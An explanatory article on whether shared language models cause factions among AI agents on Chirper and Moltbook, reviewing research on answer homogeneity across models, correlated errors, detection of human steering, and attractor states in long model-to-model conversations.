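# Shared underlying models and the formation of factions among AI agents

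## What is a faction among AI agents, and what could cause one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose and carry out actions as well as write text. Since 2023 there have been social networks on which nearly all accounts are agents that post, reply, follow and vote. These networks have tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, whose text comes from a small number of model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen.

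That common origin might keep the agents together. If a few similar models write everything, the accounts may settle on the same themes and voice, and have nothing to divide over. It might also split them by model, with Claude agents on one side and GPT agents on the other. Or the models might hardly matter, and groups might form around the characters people wrote for their agents or around who happened to talk to whom. Telling these possibilities apart requires being clear about what a group is and what it means for something to cause one.

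### Chirper and Moltbook

AI enthusiasts launched Chirper in April 2023 as a Twitter for language models. A user writes a short description of a character, and the platform's software then prompts a model to post, comment, like and follow in character without further input from the user. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, counted more than 45,000 accounts within months of the launch, all running on ChatGPT according to the developers. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, later collected data from the site for May 2023 to April 2024, covering about 70,000 agents and some 140 million posts. They report that the accounts ran on a pool of model variants during that period, so Chirper used a single model only for a short time.

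Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write the code. The site is designed like Reddit, with topic forums called submolts, threaded comments, votes, and a score called karma. Only agents are supposed to post, but people can read the site. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes most of the agents as personal assistants and coding tools that visit the site alongside their other work. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), and the site is still running. By June 2026 Moltbook listed almost 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found roughly 185,000 active agents, which had written over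 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

### The parts of an agent

Most Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the owner's machine or server and connects the parts of the agent.

The underlying model is the trained language model, after its developer's fine-tuning, that generates the agent's text. People often call it the base model, though elsewhere that term means a model before fine-tuning. The owner chooses the model and can replace it at any time without telling anyone. The persona prompt is a set of standing instructions about who the agent is, what it cares about and how it speaks. On Moltbook it is usually stored in a file called SOUL.md. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a post in which one agent described this as "a file that says who we are". The agent's memory is another set of files.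 According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), these usually leave out most of what the agent has read, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

The software itself sets when the agent wakes and what goes into its prompt. The wake-up call is known as the heartbeat. The instruction that owners add for Moltbook, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, tells the agent to fetch a page from moltbook.com and follow it if four or more hours have passed since the last check. At each heartbeat, the software gathers SOUL.md, notes from memory, Moltbook's instructions and some recent posts, sends them to the model, and publishes the response. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that conversations on Moltbook do not feed back into a model's trained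 weights. Whatever an agent carries from one day to the next is therefore text in a file.

A platform's software alone can make agents write alike. Moltbook gives every agent a file called SKILL.md that suggests things to post, including something "you helped your human with today". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found talk of "my human" in 17.2% of posts from the site's first days, and found the wording in that file. Someone who saw thousands of accounts write this way without knowing about the file might suspect a shared culture or a shared model.

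### Measuring likeness and ties

To compare texts in bulk, researchers use a model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector. A toy embedding might have two numbers, one for how much a post is about money and one for how much it is about religion. Suppose post A is (3, 4) and post B is (4, 3). Cosine similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, 12 + 12 = 24, then divides by the product of the lengths of the two vectors, 5 × 5 = 25. The result is 0.96, so the posts are close. Posts at (5, 0) and (0, 5) would score 0.

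Real embeddings are much longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used 3,072 numbers per post, and in their data two unrelated posts by different Reddit users had a similarity of about 0.11. They warn that length, genre and habitual phrasing affect the measure as well as content. A worse problem for anyone looking for factions is that two posts on opposite sides of a question can have very similar embeddings.

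Homophily is the tendency of similar agents to be connected. Suppose a network has six agents, three who write about religion and three who write about money. The agents in each group are all linked to each other, and one extra link joins the groups. Six of the seven links (86%) join agents with the same interest, but only six of the fifteen possible pairs (40%) share an interest, so the network is homophilous. This could have happened through selection, where agents pick partners who are already like them, or through influence, where they grow alike after contact. Telling these apart requires data over time. Fadaei and colleagues used weekly data from Chirper to model which new follow ties appeared and, separately, whether an agent's language moved towards that of the accounts it followed.

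Modularity is calculated from the links and a proposed division of the network into groups, without any information about the agents themselves. It is the share of links that fall within groups, minus the share expected if each agent kept its number of links but the links were placed at random. For the two triangles, that is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six agents in one group gives 0. An algorithm that searches for the best division will find a positive score even in a random network, so a modularity score means little until it is compared with scores for shuffled versions of the same network.

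### Topic clusters, follow communities and factions

A topic cluster is a set of posts or agents with similar content. Researchers can identify one using only embeddings and a clustering algorithm, and the agents in it may never have interacted. Li sorted 91,792 early Moltbook posts into 158 clusters, one of which consisted of 118 copies of the same offer to trade karma for karma.

Despite those clusters, the agents had almost no mutual contact. Li's data contain 68,207 links from a commenter to a post's author, but only 371 pairs of agents are linked in both directions. That is a reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with the 20 to 30% that Li gives for human networks. The figure probably makes the ordinary agent look more aloof than it was, because four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, nearly all on one day, which added many one-way links. Even so, with so little mutual contact, it is hard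 to see the 158 clusters as social groups.

A community in a follow network is a set of accounts with more ties among themselves than to the rest of the network. The evidence for one is a record of who follows whom, a division of the network with high modularity, and a comparison with shuffled networks. This is better evidence of grouping than shared vocabulary, though following takes an agent no effort and the feed strongly influences whom it follows. On Moltbook, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through new posts with few votes, the kind that appear at the top of an agent's feed. Submolts can't be assumed to be communities either. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that their names matched their content less and less as the site aged, while on Reddit the match held.

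A faction is a lasting group whose members favour one another over outsiders in attention, agreement or support. To show that one exists, a researcher has to follow the same members over time and find that they reply to or vote for each other more than their feeds and interests alone would explain. This last condition matters most, because shared interests can also lead agents to vote for each other. Agents who write and upvote poems form a topic cluster, and probably a follow community too. They become a faction if they give fewer votes to equally good poems by strangers. The cleanest test is to show them the same post twice, with a different author's name each time.

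### Five candidate causes

Worry about populations that all lean on one system is older than agent networks. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan brought the farming word "monoculture" into the study of algorithms with a 2021 paper on firms that screen job applicants. They proved that a shared algorithm can leave the firms with worse hires overall even when it is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement, because the firms stop making independent choices. Among agents, a monoculture is a population in which many depend on the same model or on a few similar ones. Chirper in its ChatGPT days was one in the strictest sense. (The phrase "generative monoculture", which Lai and colleagues take from earlier work, means something else, namely that a model's outputs are narrow.)

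Monoculture cannot by itself explain why a population of agents divides, though it might explain why the agents are all alike. Something that every agent shares does not put them on different sides, so a division requires a difference between the agents or between their experiences.

Suppose forty Moltbook agents spend months writing about legal rights for AI and voting for one another's posts but not for comparable posts by outsiders. What made them a faction?

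Perhaps most of the forty agents run on the same underlying model, and that model tends towards the group's subject and tone. If so, replacing a member's model but keeping its SOUL.md, memory, name and owner should make it leave the group. Switching an outsider to the shared model should make it join. The effect should show within a few posts, because the model writes every post.

The persona prompt is the more obvious possible cause, since owners may simply have written forty personas that care about AI rights. If so, swapping the SOUL.md files of a member and an outsider should also swap their membership. The prompt's effect may be strong, since Li and colleagues found that 58% of posts on Chirper shared at least one keyword with the account's self-description, against 10% for human accounts on Twitter. But that overlap is partly due to the model too, since ChatGPT may follow any description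 it is given more closely than a person follows a bio.

A visible label, such as a name, a badge or a line that gives the agent's model family, affects how other agents treat the agent that carries it. If the label holds the group together, changing it without changing the agent's text should immediately shift the votes and replies the agent receives, while its own posts stay the same, at least for a while. A false label should have the same effect as a true one. This is why some experiments tell agents which family their partners belong to, so that researchers can compare the effect of being told with the effect of the model itself.

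Interaction history covers what an agent has read, said and stored through contact with others. The forty agents may have met early, answered each other and filled their memory files with each other's names. If so, wiping those files and giving the agents a feed of unfamiliar accounts should loosen the group. If the whole network were run again from its first day, a faction might still form, but with other members or around a different subject. If the same forty regroup after a wipe, their interaction history did not cause the faction.

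The human operator is hard to separate from the other possible causes, because the operator chooses the model, writes the persona and can edit the memory. The separate cause that remains is live steering, which means telling the agent what to post, posting in its name, or running several accounts as a team. To test live steering alone, one would freeze all the files and stop the operator from intervening. A group that depended on steering should then fade. If one operator owns all forty accounts, transferring them to forty different people should also break up such a group.

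Real groups may form only when two of these causes are present together. For example, a persona might draw agents into a group when they run on one model but have no effect on another. Swapping either the persona or the model would then break up the group, so a test that swapped only one would make it look like the sole cause.

### Why platform data cannot settle it

A researcher with a download of Moltbook cannot make any of these changes and cannot see most of an agent's parts. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, used the Moltbook Observatory Archive, which covers 90,704 active agents over the site's first three weeks. They state that the archive does not record which model an agent runs on. The SOUL.md and memory files are on private machines, so the researcher cannot read them either.

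Lin and colleagues tried to identify the models behind 10,465 agents by searching their introductory posts for names such as Claude, Gemini and Llama. They found a match for 35%, but most matches were for "OpenClaw", which is the software and could be running any model. Only about 1,300 agents, one in eight, named a model family, and roughly 1,000 of those named Claude. This isn't a reliable estimate of Claude's share of Moltbook, because the agents who introduced themselves were only 6% of those registered, a keyword match doesn't prove which model an agent runs on, and owners change models over time.

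Counting accounts as separate agents is also risky, because one person can run many accounts. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and it showed some 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Li found 167 accounts with variants of the name coalition_node. If those accounts voted for each other, a community-detection algorithm would report a faction. The four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments often commented on the same post, typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person ran all four.

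It is also unclear who wrote each post. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have a model solve it. Lai and colleagues point out that the site still does not record whether owners draft or edit posts. In their survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. These owners may tinker more than most, because they were chosen for having unusually distinctive agents.

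Better records would be of limited help in showing whether a shared model causes factions. If Moltbook published the model behind every account, and Claude agents turned out to vote for other Claude agents, the shared model might not be the reason. People who choose Claude may also write different personas and follow different subjects from other owners, and may belong to the same social circles. Because the model, persona and owner vary together, observation alone would not show which one explains the votes.

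### The restart of February 2026

An accident changed one of the five causes almost in isolation. On 31 January 2026, the open database forced Moltbook offline. When the site came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used this to check a method for detecting human steering.

Li's method relies on the heartbeat, which should make an agent left to itself post at fairly even intervals. A person who prompts the agent will break that rhythm. For each agent with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a result below 0.5 (regular) as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 (irregular) as a sign of human prompting. Of 22,020 agents, 7,807 had posted enough to classify. About 27% of these were regular, 37% were irregular, and the rest fell in between. Among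 the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular. Li infers that agents under active human direction came back first, and that irregular timing therefore indicates human steering.

Li also identified the first account to raise each of six themes that had made headlines, including AI consciousness and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. Three of these accounts were irregular, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify. From this, Li concludes that people drove the site's most famous stories.

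The restart result is weaker than it looks. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the early returners had attentive owners, but attentive owners don't necessarily dictate posts. The arithmetic is also flawed. Li describes computing the gaps over an agent's whole record and mentions no step that removes the shutdown. (Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.) An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps and one of 68 hours, would score about 1.9, well into the "human" range. If the long gap were 44 hours, it would still score 1.5. Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular, whether or not a person was directing its posts.

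The six themes are also weak evidence. Only four of the first accounts could be scored, and if about 27% of agents are regular, there is a nearly 30% chance that four picked at random would include no regular agents. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. The supporting signals are in the expected direction but weak. For example, the share of owner accounts with no followers rose from 18% among the most regular agents to 29% among the most irregular.

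A comparison of posts before and after the shutdown comes closer to testing the operator hypothesis. Hostile talk about humans fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.14%, while talk of secret languages held steady, which is roughly what one would expect if people had been pushing the first theme but not the second. However, the restart also changed which agents were on the site. Promoters returned quickly and casual accounts slowly, so a theme could have shrunk just because the agents posting about it had stayed away. People clearly steered some of what appeared on Moltbook then, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much. No similar accident let researchers test the effects of the model, the persona or the memory, so they have had to build their own agents and swap those parts.

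## How similar are the answers of different language models?

The simplest way to find out what agents share through their underlying models is to test the models on their own. Researchers ask many models the same question, with no persona prompt, memory or feed, and compare the answers. If Claude, GPT and Qwen answer alike under those conditions, agents that run on them start out inclined to give similar answers.

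The best-known comparison is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions, such as requests for a motto or a product description, from records of real chatbot use. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allowed plenty of randomness in word choice. They computed embeddings of the answers and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of answers to the same question.

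When a single model answered the same question 50 times, its answers were usually very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

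In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, the answers formed two clusters. The larger centered on "time is a river" and the smaller on "time is a weaver".

### One river and many rarities

The two clumps were mostly a product of the map. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer. Such a map's two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so the team also had a model read the 750 answers and note what each compared time to.

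A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The same labelling, applied to 2,150 answers from the original project, found the river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets also contained many rare images.

Schaeffer and colleagues measure this kind of variety with an "effective number" of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same amount of variety. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Suppose 80% of answers say river, 10% say thief and 10% say weaver. To get the entropy, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

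−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

An 80/10/10 split among three ideas has an entropy of 0.64, and the exponential of 0.64 is about 1.9. Three equally common ideas would score 3, and a 50/50 split between two would score 2. The 80/10/10 split therefore scores almost the same as the 50/50 split, even though one idea is far more common than the others, so the score means little without the share of the most common idea.

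The real data gave almost exactly this result. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, and 85.1% of the answers used the river. Counting every metaphor in every answer raises the effective number to 6.23, but much of the extra variety comes from five models that tended to offer several options. Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind idea, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

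The correction matters for the question of factions because the models share the same most common answer. If half of them had mostly answered with rivers and half with weavers, agents would have had an existing difference to divide over.

### What to compare a similarity score with

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what the score would be if the models were not converging. *Artificial Hivemind* compares it only with pairs of answers to different questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is very easy to exceed. Two strangers who each wrote a metaphor about time would exceed it, because their texts would share a subject, a language and a rough length.

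Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as a river and a thief. The median score for these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. So a score above 0.8 often means only that two answers have the same subject and a similar style.

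About 61% of the original same-question pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some real sameness remains after the correction. The 61% comes from a test with a sampling method intended to increase variety, and the ordinary settings gave at least as much repetition.

Another of the original measurements suggests that the models are still distinguishable. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers most similar to one another and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model's answers were clearly distinct from every other model's, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

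The obvious baseline is how similar people's answers are. People have used rivers as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so a human crowd might also produce many river metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using replies that volunteers had written for an older chat dataset. They had about three human replies to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages, and they gave the same prompts to 23 models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The models' answers were more similar to one another than the people's were in every language except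 Basque. But the models also wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues found that length does not explain the repetition within one model, but they did not run that check for different models, so some of the gap between 0.750 and 0.657 may come from length and format.

One-word answers can be compared without embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name an example from each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and flowers, and also to "pick a word". Each model received each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

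For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004. On average, the most popular answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Oak got only 31% among the students. In the 14 categories with full human data, counting one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The procedures differed slightly, since the students listed everything they could think of and the models gave a single word, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. These results are the best evidence that models are more alike than people, at least when a question has an obvious answer.

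The census also found a slight resemblance between models of the same family. Parikh compared the models by their less common answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour. About 43 would be expected if relatives shared only a general tendency to give common or rare answers. An agent's model family leaves traces in what it writes, but they are small compared with the preferences that all families share.

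### Where the similarity comes from

Jiang and colleagues left the causes open. One possible cause is the text that models learn from before any fine-tuning, since developers draw on much the same web pages and books. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this on versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen that had been through only this first stage, and so simply continued whatever text they received. When the text was "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's continuations ranged from worms to rubber bands. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, the continuations became much less varied. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% respectively. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

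So much of the agreement exists before fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that it comes from old human text, because recent training text may include chatbot conversations, as Fortier and colleagues suspect Qwen's does. Models also don't simply give the most common word. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but in Parikh's census, 92% of the answers for vegetables were carrot and less than 1% were potato.

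A second possible cause of similar answers is fine-tuning, which has two main steps. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests and responses. In preference training, they train it to favour responses that people or other models rate highly. Instruction tuning appears to matter more, even though critics have often blamed preference training for bland and uniform output, and developers who reward the same qualities should end up with more similar models. The evidence comes from open models whose developers published a copy after each step. In one OLMo model, the census's most popular answers rose from 23% of answers to 54% with instruction tuning, and stood at 57% after all the later training. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in longer answers.

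Instruction tuning seems to work mainly by making a model's most likely answers even more likely. Parikh examined the OLMo model's probabilities and found that, even before tuning, it ranked the census's top answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Tuning did not change that figure, but it gave the model's top-ranked answer more of the probability. Fortier and colleagues added "Time is a sandwich" to a set of about a thousand training examples for Llama, but the tuned model kept writing about rivers. It took five to seven copies for the model to adopt the new metaphor, whereas a single example of a metaphor it already tended to use was enough to make that metaphor more common.

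Still, developers have a lot of control over how strongly a model favours particular answers. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share an original training run but differ in what DeepSeek did afterwards. The earlier version gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while the later one did so in seven categories and was among the most unusual models in the census.

A third possible cause is training on the output of other models, which would pass one model's habits to the next. The evidence for this is weaker. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries. After instruction tuning, it did so 27 times in 198. Parikh searched the instruction data and found synthetic examples involving a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. But the word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, and later training cut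 its share of the model's answers from 14% to 2%. Settling the question would require retraining the model without the model-written examples.

On this evidence, the shared preferences mostly begin in early training and become strong in instruction tuning. All of the evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones. Claude, GPT and Gemini probably developed in a similar way, but outsiders can't inspect their intermediate versions.

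### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Questions with right answers can also be used to test whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different developers, which suggests that shared errors won't disappear as models improve.

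Later results are consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Some wrong options are simply tempting, however, and would attract people too. That makes the human comparison by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, especially useful. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

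*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli gives 5.8 for human annotators. The comparison may favor people somewhat, because people defined the right answers. If the models all use a stricter sense of "follows" than people do, the resulting differences count as shared errors.

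The gap between models and people is even larger in forecasting, though the evidence is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from separate research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Models from different families tend to fail together almost as strongly as models from the same family, which suggests that families are not natural camps with their own characteristic mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

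Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A few of the 17 may be due to errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, which would count against every model.

Shared errors make it harder to study how agents influence one another. If a hundred agents on a network repeat the same false claim, the claim may have spread from one to another, or the agents may have arrived at it separately because their models tend to get the same things wrong.

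### How far instructions move the default

Most of these tests used bare questions, whereas an agent on a network nearly always has a persona prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues came closer to that situation by wording their request for a metaphor in five different ways, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective wording was in effect a one-line persona, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés. With that wording, one measure of how many directions the embeddings of all the models' answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

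The ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not sort roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%, which makes both figures less certain. Instructions can clearly make the most common idea less frequent, but it is less clear that they add many new ones.

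Requests for unusual answers can also move many models to the same new favourite. Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" and got 12 different fruits, compared with four when the request was just for a fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. If a thousand owners tell their agents to be unconventional, many of those agents may make the same unconventional choices.

So the underlying models give agents a strong common default, but instructions can move them away from it. Agents with blank or similar personas should sound similar whichever model family they run on. To make their answers vary, owners would probably have to give them different instructions, and a persona that names a particular interest should do more than one that just asks for originality. All of this concerns a model's first answer to a single request. In a conversation, each reply becomes part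 of the next prompt, so two models' replies could move each other away from the default or closer to it.

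## Where do long conversations between models end up?

In a long conversation, a small habit that both models share has many chances to grow. The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the new model. The company's researchers connected two copies of Opus 4, gave them few instructions beyond phrases like "You have complete freedom", and let them talk.

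In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other at great length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a type of content or style that conversations settle into from many different starting points.

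Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this. Even when its researchers gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of letting it talk freely, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. But when they let the two copies end the conversation, the copies stopped after about seven turns, having expressed a lot of gratitude but no mysticism. So the later phases occur partly because neither copy can end the conversation.

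### How a small tendency could grow

The most popular explanation comes from Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. Alexander compares the conversations to having ChatGPT reproduce a picture, then reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times. A bias too slight to notice in one copy ends up taking over the picture. In the same way, Claude might lean slightly towards spiritual talk, as part of a warm and open-minded character, and each instance might return a slightly stronger version of what it received. If every reply contained 5% more of this talk than the message before it, the 50th reply would contain about 11.5 times as much as the first message (1.05^50).

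In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview about Anthropic's experiments, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish only partly accept this account. Bowman thinks it "feels about right", but Fish points out that simple amplification should produce ever deeper philosophy, whereas the real conversations go from philosophy to manic joy and then to near silence. Bowman mentions that whatever topic the copies start with, they reach a natural stopping point, begin thanking each other for the conversation, and carry on. This may explain the changes of phase, since copies that can't leave the conversation have little except politeness left to amplify.

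If Alexander is right, conversations between models with different leanings should end up in different places. They did in a small 2026 experiment (*models have some pretty funny attractor states*). A researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, took several models and had two copies of each talk to each other for 30 turns, using five different opening prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures, Grok drifted into "word salad", and Claude Opus 4.5 discussed its own nature and then said goodbye repeatedly.

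GPT-5.2's habit was hard to suppress. The researcher gave it nine rules against designing systems, writing code and similar things, but the copies had still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the prompt also named a topic, climbing, the copies stayed on it but talked like engineers diagnosing a fault.

The end state can also change during fine-tuning. The researcher ran the same test on copies of the open model OLMo from different stages of its training. Early in instruction tuning, the copies repeated stock assistant phrases. Late in reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for preferred outputs, four of five conversations ended in short, meditative messages. The end state may therefore depend more on the version of a model than on its family.

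These findings are based on about five conversations per model, which the researcher judged by reading them. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noticed that the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to know from the start that they were talking to another AI. The researcher may have given them a different system prompt from the one the post describes.

### Debates between copies and between different models

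In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured these end states and tested what happens when different models talk to each other. They used seven models, mostly small and cheap: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They also ran some shorter conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

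Each conversation was a 20-turn debate on one of 20 topics, which ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. The prompts told one speaker that it believed in the proposal and the other that it did not. The speakers were copies of one model in self-play and two different models in mixed-play. Self-play provides a baseline for each model, so the difference between the two conditions shows the effect of the partner.

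Ko and Geiping turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so they could compare a debate about zoos with one about taxes. They treated the last message as the end point. In self-play, all the debates started in the same area and then moved apart by model. This also happened when both speakers were neutral "discussants" with no side to defend, so the assigned roles were not the cause. When the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds, which vary the random choice of words, each model returned to roughly the same area. A second embedding method gave a similar picture.

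Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these areas are with a basin separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its end points from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's area is separate from its neighbour's.

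Unfortunately, the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of the two sets' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two equally wide regions with the same centre would therefore score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

Other results are better evidence that the end points differ by model. A silhouette score measures whether points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the end points by model gave 0.066, which is low but higher than almost any random grouping would give. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The models' regions seem to be real but broad, and they overlap a good deal.

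In self-play, debates on different topics ended closer together than they began for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but further apart for the other five models. A strict attractor would draw different starting points together, which is presumably why Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like".

### Who moves towards whom

Three more measures describe what happens when two models debate each other. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that, in self-play, model A ends at (0, 0) and model B at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 3) and B at (6, 0).

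Pair contraction is the share of the original gap that has closed. The gap was 10 and is now √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the contraction is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. Partnerward pull is the fraction of the straight line towards its partner's self-play end point that a model has covered. That is 2/10 = 0.2 for A and 4/10 = 0.4 for B. A's sideways movement of 3 does not count towards its pull. A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's pull, or 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. It is positive because B moved further towards A than A moved towards B.

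In the real debates, mixed pairs closed 23.6% of the gap on average. The results ranged from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash, which is within the margin of error of zero, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. In that last pair, GPT-4.1 nano had a pull of 0.665 and GPT-4o mini had a pull of about 0.30. These add up to nearly 1, so on average the two models met at almost the same point along the line. Most of the remaining 32% of the gap must have been perpendicular to that line.

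They were also the only two models from the same family that Ko and Geiping paired. Models from the same family may converge especially quickly, but one pair isn't enough evidence for that, and GPT-4o mini also closed 52.7% of the gap with Gemini Flash.

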